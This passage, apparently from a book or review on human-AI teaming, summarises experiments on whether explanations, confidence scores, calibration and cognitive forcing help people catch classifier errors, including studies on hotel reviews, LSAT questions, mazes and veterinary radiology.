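The hotel-review experiment mentioned earlier was among the first to measure whether explanations improve people's own decisions. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fake ones written by crowd workers. Their classifier gave each word a fixed weight, so the display could highlight the words with the largest weights without needing a surrogate model. A separate group of 80 crowd workers saw each version of the display, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

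| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| AI's label | 61.9% |
| AI's label and similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's label and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| AI's label and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| AI alone | 87.0% |

Explanations shown without the label helped other groups only slightly. The gain was statistically significant for highlighted words but not for similar reviews. Even the gain from highlighting may have come from the practice reviews, where some participants noticed that "my" was common in a deceptive review.

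Adding a heatmap to the label raised accuracy by more than 10 points, but this may simply be because people followed the AI more. Those with the heatmap followed 78.7% of its predictions and were 72.5% accurate, which implies that they followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. A person who followed the same share at random would have been about 71% accurate. Highlighting random words also made people follow the AI more than the label alone did, although not as much as the real heatmap.

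People were just as easily swayed by numbers. They followed the AI more when the display gave its accuracy, even when it falsely gave the figure as 50%. This effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) pointed out that when the AI is right 87% of the time and people do no better than chance, anything that makes people follow the AI more will raise their accuracy. They chose a task on which people and the AI were closer in accuracy, and tested a confidence score as well as an explanation. Bansal and colleagues later designed their experiments to avoid the same problem.

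### Two properties of a confidence score

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. For example, when a calibrated weather model gives an 80% chance of rain, it should rain on about 80% of such days (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*). Neural networks are often overconfident, so answers they give with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time.

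A separate property, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is whether the model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A common measure is the AUC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means it separates them perfectly.

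Suppose two classifiers each get 80 of 100 cases right:

| | Confidence shown | Cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Classifier B | 96% | 50 | 48 |
| | 64% | 50 | 32 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. But A shows the same number every time, so its AUC is 0.5 and its score can't help identify which 20 answers are wrong. B's AUC is 0.75. A person who is right 70% of the time on any group of these cases can't use A's score to do better than always following the AI, which gets 80 right. With B, they can follow the AI when it shows 96% and use their own answer when it shows 64%, which gets 48 + 35 = 83 right.

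*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains this by defining calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. Within each group, the probability the model gives a label must equal how often that label is correct. The weakest form puts all cases in a single group, so the model only has to give the overall frequency of each label. Software that called every alert in the security operations centre described earlier benign with 99.99% confidence would meet this standard.

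A model can also be badly calibrated but separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, for example by showing 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one. Engineers can often repair calibration afterwards by converting each score into a more accurate one. No conversion can make classifier A's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, because they are all the same. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) therefore measures the two properties separately.

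### When better reliance did not raise accuracy

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, 72 crowd workers used eight facts from census data, such as age and occupation, to guess whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer first and then chose whether to use the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right on similar people. These confidence scores were well calibrated, and the experimenters chose cases spread evenly across scores from 50% to 100%.

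Without the confidence score, people switched to the AI about equally often at every confidence level. With the score, they switched much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%. Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration, although they measured reliance. The effect appeared even when people had to hand over the decision without seeing the AI's answer.

However, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. People were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Displaying confidence probably did not help because the same cases were hard for both. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, including the lowest, so they gained nothing by going back to their own answer when its confidence was low. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already.

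Zhang and colleagues tried to give some people an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83%. Each of the eight conditions also had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain.

A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart showing how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. People switched about equally often at every level of confidence, as they had with no extra information, and accuracy did not improve. The experiment tested only one kind of chart on nine people, so it is weak evidence against explanations in general.

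More recent results are mixed. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone. Their accuracy after seeing that answer was 49.8%, although the experimenters had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

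### Equal accuracy, different teams

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested whether people benefit from a confidence score that separates an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer.

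The experimenters set the AI's accuracy and AUC. Four groups had AIs that were 66% accurate but differed in AUC. A fifth group had an AI with an AUC of 0.99 that was only 55% accurate, about the same as people alone.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
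| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from Li and Steyvers' mathematical model, applied to a person who is right 55% of the time on every trial. Such a person should follow the AI whenever its confidence implies that it is right more than 55% of the time. Call that level of confidence the switch point. The team's accuracy is then

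0.55 × P(confidence below the switch point) + P(confidence above it and the AI is right).

The model assumes that confidence, on a log-odds scale, follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. The further apart the curves are, the more of the AI's errors fall below the switch point, where the person's own answer replaces the AI's.

People came close to the ideal in every group. People using an AI with an AUC of 0.99 were 12 points more accurate than the better AI alone, which is clear complementarity. The weaker AI with an AUC of 0.99 also helped people more than the stronger AIs with AUCs of 0.89 or less. So a clinic that picks the most accurate model could end up with a less accurate team.

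The dot task favoured this result in a way that the census data did not. Every animation had the same mix of colours, so the cases where the AI had low confidence were not especially hard for people. An AUC of 0.99 also means that the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers found that AUC varied widely among real language models and tended to rise with accuracy, so a buyer may not often have to choose between high AUC and high accuracy.

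### Calibration alone, and models that flag their errors

Showing confidence can also make people's answers less accurate. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, had 135 people classify blurry or distorted photographs with help from one of three classifiers. Displaying confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. The worst classifier was also the most poorly calibrated, so its scores may have misled people. However, the display with confidence shaded several possible answers, while the display without it showed only one, which could explain part of the difference.

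Nizri and colleagues changed calibration directly. They showed people forecasts of rain and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the model did not change how much people said they trusted it, nor did it bring their decisions closer to its forecasts. Decisions did move closer when the researchers corrected the displayed probabilities for the way people perceive them. Research on decisions suggests that people treat a stated 90% as if it were nearer 80%, so the corrected display shows about 90% when the true figure is 80%, which makes the displayed number less calibrated. A similar experiment on loan applications produced the same pattern.

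Ordinary calibration may not be enough, partly because people have information that the model doesn't. Suppose software gives each of 100 patients a 70% chance of cancer, and 70 of them have it. A doctor has felt a lump in 50 of the patients, and 45 of those 50 have cancer. Of the other 50, only 25 do. The score is calibrated for the whole group, but it is too low for the patients with a lump and too high for those without one. Nalisnick and colleagues cite theoretical work in which Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez conclude that a model's confidence should also be calibrated within groups of cases defined by the person's own confidence.

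Researchers associated with the US Air Force Research Laboratory have studied image classifiers that they call "calibrated". Engineers train these models on unfamiliar images as well as the categories they need to recognise, so that the models' confidence drops when they are likely to be wrong. This training affects both the calibration of the confidence scores and how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025), 130 people checked labels on photographs of cats and dogs. A green border meant confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant less. Comments that the model was accurate when confident were more than four times as common among people with the calibrated model as among people with an ordinary model, which showed high confidence whether or not it was right. Earlier experiments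 by the same group found that people also performed better and decided faster with calibrated models.

In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) went further and gave every error a yellow border. Each screen showed 15 photographs, 5 of them with wrong labels, and people had 18 seconds to correct them. When the errors were on photographs of cats and dogs, people corrected an average of 4.57 of the 5. When the errors were on photographs of other animals, such as squirrels, people understood the model better and worked faster but corrected only 4.25. Harris and colleagues suggest that this small difference could be due to chance or a sign of complacency.

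Some participants checked only the photographs with yellow borders and left the green ones to the model. Later systems use confidence in a similar way, to decide which cases a person sees. Other participants noticed that every error had a yellow border but still checked all 15. Others ignored the borders and checked every photograph, and one of them wrote that having to do this "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

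## 2020 to 2023: experiments test whether explanations help people catch errors

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people make more accurate decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal and colleagues went back over these experiments and noticed a flaw. In each one, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, and it was still more accurate than those people were with its help. Four of the results they collected are:

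| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting the nutrients in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every row, the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. Zhang and colleagues had pointed out that a gap like this can also make explanations look useful when they only persuade people to agree with the AI.

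### An AI no better than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. One group judged whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, a second did the same for 50 book reviews, and a third answered 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In pilot tests, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions right. The AI got 84%, 84% and 65%. People who got more than 90% of the reviews right earned an extra bonus, which they could not get by copying the AI.

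About 100 people did each task with each version of the display. Some worked alone, and some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others also saw one of these explanations:

- The *top-one* explanation supported the AI's answer. For reviews, it highlighted the words that LIME found most influential. For LSAT questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences.
- The *top-two* explanation also gave the case for the AI's second choice.
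- The *adaptive* explanation covered one answer when the AI's confidence was high and two when it was low.

A researcher wrote the LSAT arguments, drawing partly on a preparation book, because no software could produce reasonable ones at the time. The review task also had an adaptive version in which a researcher chose the phrases to highlight, to test whether better explanations would be more effective.

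People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, whichever version of the display they saw. In the main experiment on beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw a top-one explanation. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence improved accuracy over working alone by 2.2% on the book reviews and 20.1% on the LSAT questions. Adding an explanation never improved accuracy significantly over showing the answer and confidence alone. The beer experiment could have missed a small benefit, but its results make a gain of more than about one percentage point unlikely.

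The totals don't show that, on the beer reviews and LSAT questions, top-one explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, the trade-off described earlier. On the book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that most people found easy. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so they may have noticed obvious mistakes and become wary of the AI.

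Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence score. On the beer reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was most confident about, and on 18 of the other 25. Someone who copied the AI on the first 25 and ignored it on the rest, where they were right 82% of the time, would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 right. That is 89%, the same as the people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence. To improve on that, an explanation would have to help people catch the one error the AI made with high confidence, or help them judge the other 25 reviews more accurately.

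Adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but did not make them significantly more accurate. Phrases picked by a researcher did not significantly improve accuracy either, although on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw them rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. For the LSAT questions, the researchers had written an argument in the same style for every answer, so the arguments for wrong answers sounded as good as those for right ones. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should aim to inform people instead of convincing them.

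### Transparent models and missed mistakes

Highlighted words reveal only a little about a model, so people may need to see more of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants gave a number rather than choosing a class, so they could move part of the way towards the model's advice, and most predictions were neither simply right nor simply wrong. But the experiments also tested whether people would notice a very large mistake.

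The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying features such as floor area by fixed weights and adding up the results. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but everyone saw the same apartments, and the two versions gave identical predictions for nearly all of them.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better than everyone else at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they did not follow their model more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs, although doing so would have made them more accurate.

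The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. But the harm may be limited to very strange cases. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people moved away from the prediction by about the same amount whether or not they saw the weights.

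The last two experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't almost disappeared.

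### Explanations that let people check the answer

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why explanations so often fail. One, from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the model's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached that answer.

Fok and Weld's best example is a maze. Suppose an AI is asked whether any path leads to the exit, and it answers yes and draws one. Finding a path through a large maze is slow, but checking whether a drawn path crosses a wall is quick. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If the drawn path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's answer is right, but if it crosses one, the person still doesn't know whether another path leads to the exit.

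The same kind of explanation can help people check an AI's answer on one task but not on another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm settles the question. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening, the reader still can't tell whether the label is right, because the review may go on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are positive, so the reader has no reason to be suspicious. When a correct answer comes with a bad explanation, someone who notices may reject the answer, and even if they don't, they still have to do the task from scratch.

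For some tasks, no explanation could enable people to verify the AI's answer. For example, whether a defendant will commit another crime depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer:

| | Results | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation did not allow verification | 24 | 3 |
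| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three exceptions in the first row come from Bansal and colleagues. In all three exceptions, people also achieved complementarity when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. The tasks in the five successes include trivia questions, questions about Wikipedia articles, and mazes.

This pattern is striking but weaker than it looks. The results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Two of the five successes used interactive explanations, so the interaction may have helped. Bansal and colleagues, who included Weld, list a third success, Feng and Boyd-Graber's trivia study, among experiments *without* complementarity, on the grounds that the AI was better than top trivia players.

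New experiments could test this account. Suppose people must say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the AI's path to its chosen exit won't help, because people still can't tell whether another exit is closer. Drawing the shortest path to each exit should help. Classification often has this form. For example, a doctor choosing between two diagnoses needs to know how well the evidence fits each one.

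### The effort of checking

People may not bother to check an AI's answer even when they can. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

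This could explain the LSAT result, because following an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as thinking about the question. Participants' comments fit this. Among those who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the explanations, 17% of those judging reviews said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning, compared with only 2% of those answering LSAT questions.

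Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was reachable, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people alone were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation was the AI's path to its chosen exit, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The first four experiments measured how often people accepted a wrong answer:

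| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the AI's path in a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighting the AI's path in a large maze | Fell |
| Giving the path as written directions instead ("left, up, right") | Rose to about the level with no explanation |
| Turning the path blue where it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
| Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

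Only 15 people saw the blue path, so the figure of zero is uncertain. One of the theory's predictions was also wrong, as the highlighted path did not help in medium mazes. But in large mazes, people's overall accuracy rose as over-reliance fell, so they had not simply become more reluctant to accept advice. The fifth experiment measured how much money explanations were worth to people, and they valued them more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

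The bonus changed neither the maze nor the explanation, so the explanation's content can't account for the bonus's effect. But all these experiments used a nearly ideal explanation. The path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who followed it to the end could tell whether the AI was right. A heatmap on a scan has no equivalent sign of error. Paying a radiologist more to study the heatmap might make them more careful, but it would not make the heatmap better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

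### What the person already knows

The third account starts from the person's own knowledge. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give it a mathematical form in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let *f*(*x*) be the correct label for a case *x* and *g*(*x*) the model's label, so that the model is wrong whenever the two differ. Methods such as LIME calculate an explanation from *g* alone. Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that once people have seen the case and the model's label, such an explanation adds no information about the correct label, or about whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The proof assumes that the model's label is already the best guess it can make.

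They illustrate this with an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic. If the display highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, but not whether the model is right to do so.

A confidence score also comes from the model, and it can help people find the model's errors, but only if they know that low scores tend to go with wrong answers. Someone has to compare the model's answers with correct labels to find that out. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest putting such information into explanations. A display could show, for example, how often the model is right when it bases its answer on the word "Chicago".

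Two kinds of knowledge can help people catch a model's errors. The first is *relevance*, meaning which features should matter. A radiologist can discount a prediction of lung cancer that rests on a mark outside the lungs. The second is *mechanism*, meaning whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction. People can use it to question a model that treats education as a sign of low income. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake had little of either. "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review in that dataset, perhaps because people inventing a stay named the city instead of a particular street, but few participants would have known that. People could also learn a pattern like this from an explanation and use it in later cases.

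Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the role of such knowledge by asking people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 from their age and education, with advice from a simulated model. Participants who saw the two facts labelled only "feature A" and "feature B" agreed with the model more often, presumably because they had little basis for disagreeing. Those who saw the real names agreed more often when the explanation matched their intuitions, for instance that education matters more than age. This shows that people use their intuitions to judge explanations. Whether this makes them more accurate depends on whether the intuitions are right. For example, a doctor with a mistaken belief about a disease would be most easily persuaded by a model whose explanations matched it.

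The three accounts are compatible, and Fok and Weld accept that verifying an answer requires some knowledge, even if it is only knowing what counts as a valid path through a maze. Their recommendations differ. Fok and Weld would look for explanations that show whether the answer is correct, Vasconcelos and colleagues would make checking easier or more worthwhile, and Chen, Feng and colleagues would fit explanations to what the user knows. The maze experiments support the first two accounts but provide little evidence about the third, because everyone knows that a path can't go through a wall.

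### Highlighted features and similar examples

Experiments that compare styles of explanation give a better test of the third account. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while half predicted incomes and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then again with an AI that was right on 10 of them. For 8 cases, the display showed the features or words that LIME identified as important. For the other 8, it showed the two most similar training cases, with the AI's prediction and the correct label for each.

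| | People alone | With important features | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People shown examples as explanations were more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than the AI, which was right 62.5% of the time. Showing them important features instead raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, as in Bansal and colleagues' beer and LSAT tasks.

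Adding up the counts for both tasks shows where the difference came from:

| First answer and AI's answer | Final result | Important features | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Wrong | 18 of 31 (58%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Person wrong, AI right | Wrong | 10 of 35 (29%) | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Both right | Wrong | 6 of 95 (6%) | 0 of 88 (0%) |
| Both wrong | Right | 3 of 47 (6%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

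The first two rows correspond to *o* and *u* in the earlier example with 100 cases. Examples reduced over-reliance but somewhat increased under-reliance, so people seem partly to have exchanged one kind of error for the other. The last row is more surprising, because people who saw similar examples reached the right answer in a quarter of the cases that the earlier example counted as lost, where the person and the AI were both wrong.

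Most of the benefit seems to have come from displays showing that the AI had been wrong on both of the similar examples. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong, and never when it was right. People gave the correct answer in 20 of those 23 cases, but in only 14 of the other 55 (25%), hardly better than with important features (16 of 78, or 21%). So the examples may have helped mainly by showing that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case. A good confidence score might have helped as much, but the experiment did not include one.

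This also fits Chen, Feng and colleagues' theory. The correct labels on the similar examples are information about *f*, so the proof does not rule out a benefit. But Chen, Liao and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory. The study was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them consider the explanations more carefully than they would at work.

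Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, ran a larger comparison with 274 people. Each person identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right on 7 of the 12. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw highlighted regions, two similar photographs from the training data, or similar photographs with highlighting. Their results, converted into over-reliance and under-reliance, were:

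| Explanation | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted regions | 16% | 67% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 21% | 51% | 65.4% |
| Similar photographs with highlighting | 27% | 50% | 63.4% |

All four groups were more accurate than both the AI and their own first answers, but no explanation improved on the suggestion alone. Similar photographs made people more willing to accept both good and bad advice. These two effects largely cancelled out, so final accuracy changed little. In a second part of the experiment, similar photographs seemed to make people better at predicting the AI's suggestions, but as with the apartment prices, understanding the model better did not help people catch its mistakes.

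One likely reason the two studies disagree is that Casolin and colleagues left out the labels, so their participants could not see whether the AI had been right about the similar photographs. For 4 of the 5 wrong suggestions, both photographs showed the species the AI had wrongly named, so they probably looked like evidence for the suggestion. The tasks and participants also differed, and nobody in the bird experiment had to think aloud, so the missing labels may not fully explain the disagreement.

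Other comparisons are just as mixed. Casolin and colleagues cite two studies. In an image experiment by Humer and colleagues, examples helped people identify wrong advice, while highlighting had no significant effect. A clinical study by Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the two styles in how often people accepted recommendations. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite work by Wang and Yin in which showing examples did worse than showing important features. The term "example-based" covers displays with and without correct labels, so the style alone is unsurprisingly a poor guide to the results.

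An explanation's content may matter more. The explanations that helped in *AI, Take the Wheel*, for example, cited specific evidence that people could compare with the question.

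## From 2021: changing when and how people see the classifier's advice

Explanations can help only people who study them, and in most of the early experiments people could read the AI's answer, glance at the highlighted words and move on. Researchers then shifted their focus from what the model shows to what the person must do before accepting its advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI support, similarly divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the AI, such as explanations and confidence scores, and those that get people to weigh the evidence for themselves.

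Some such designs came from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They argue that people rarely think through each recommendation, because that takes effort. Instead, people decide how much to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. An explanation may then just make the AI look more competent.

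### Answer first, wait or ask

Buçinca and colleagues showed crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to make each meal lower in carbohydrates. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about 10, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about 10. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and recommended replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

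In some blocks of questions, participants worked alone. In others, they saw the AI's advice at once, with four suggested replacements and an estimate of how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One version of this display also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the remaining blocks, participants got the same advice and explanation under one of three rules:

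- *Answer first.* They gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their mind.
- *Wait.* They looked at a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.
- *Ask.* They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.

Each person did two blocks, using a different version in each. Each block had 12 questions that counted, and the AI was wrong on 3 of them. Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people but analysed data from 199, mainly because 49 had kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

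| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

In cases where the AI was wrong, people working alone found the right ingredient about half the time, but people who saw the AI's advice at once almost never did. Forcing recovered a little less than half of that loss and cut the share of the AI's wrong ingredients that people accepted from 64% to 48%. The experiment detected no difference between the three rules, but it may have been too small to do so.

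Yet forcing made no significant difference to accuracy over all the questions, apparently because it also led people to reject some good advice. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice at once and about 67% with forcing, though Buçinca and colleagues did not test this difference. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a small loss on its right answers was enough to cancel most of a large gain on its errors. People's overall accuracy stayed well below the AI's 75% with or without forcing.

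Participants found the system more complex with forcing, but this drawback was smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing, 3.78 when the advice appeared at once, and 3.13 with no AI. The difference between the first two ratings could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people did better on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system less. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between what people like and what works, but it could also mean that people who noticed the errors stopped trusting the AI.

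Forcing may not help everyone equally. Participants completed a short questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by similar amounts in both halves of the sample, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. The halves differed more on the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. The higher-scoring half improved from 2% to 11%, while the lower-scoring half's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. The higher-scoring half, which benefited most, was also the one that liked forcing less than seeing the advice at once.

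Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in conversations with AI, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition. Thinking harder may not help much on a task like this, where people have few ways to check a prediction. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, notes that some studies have found that forcing makes automation bias worse.

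Another approach is to explain only part of the AI's solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar, and found that partial explanations reduced over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* found less over-reliance with partial solutions than with no explanation, but the least with complete solutions. One would expect this if being able to check the AI's answer matters more than having to put in effort. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a complete path that was easy to check reduced over-reliance without any forcing.

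An AI can also ask the person questions. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that such questions made people more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. Showing the AI's confidence had a similar effect. The paper warns that questions may also lead people to overthink and reject good advice.

### Who goes first

Answering first is the easiest of these rules to adopt at work, and it is how radiologists were supposed to use computer-aided detection. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded their diagnosis first, then saw the assessment and could revise their answers.

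The AI gave its confidence in each finding and added a red triangle if this was at least 60%. When a triangle appeared, radiologists who saw it from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Some of that agreement would have occurred without the AI, because many of the findings really were there. Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked at findings on either side of the 60% line, where the AI's confidence was nearly the same but only some findings had a triangle:

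| AI's confidence | Triangle | Marked present, advice at once | Marked present, answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The share rose by 28 points among radiologists who saw the advice immediately and by 15 points among those who answered before seeing it. The second group changed very few answers after seeing the triangles, so most of their rise must reflect real differences between the findings. Seeing a triangle early therefore added roughly 13 points. This effect was minimal for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

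Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice did better when the AI was wrong, but worse when it was right. On findings about which experts usually agree, their accuracy when the AI was wrong was 66%, compared with 62% for those who saw the advice at once. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. With so few radiologists, the difference when the AI was wrong is within the margin of error, but the direction is what one would expect if early advice pulls people towards the AI's answer whether or not it is right.

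Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they revised about 5%. This supports the concern that people in sequential designs stick to their first answer. These radiologists also found the AI less useful than the other group did and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per dog.

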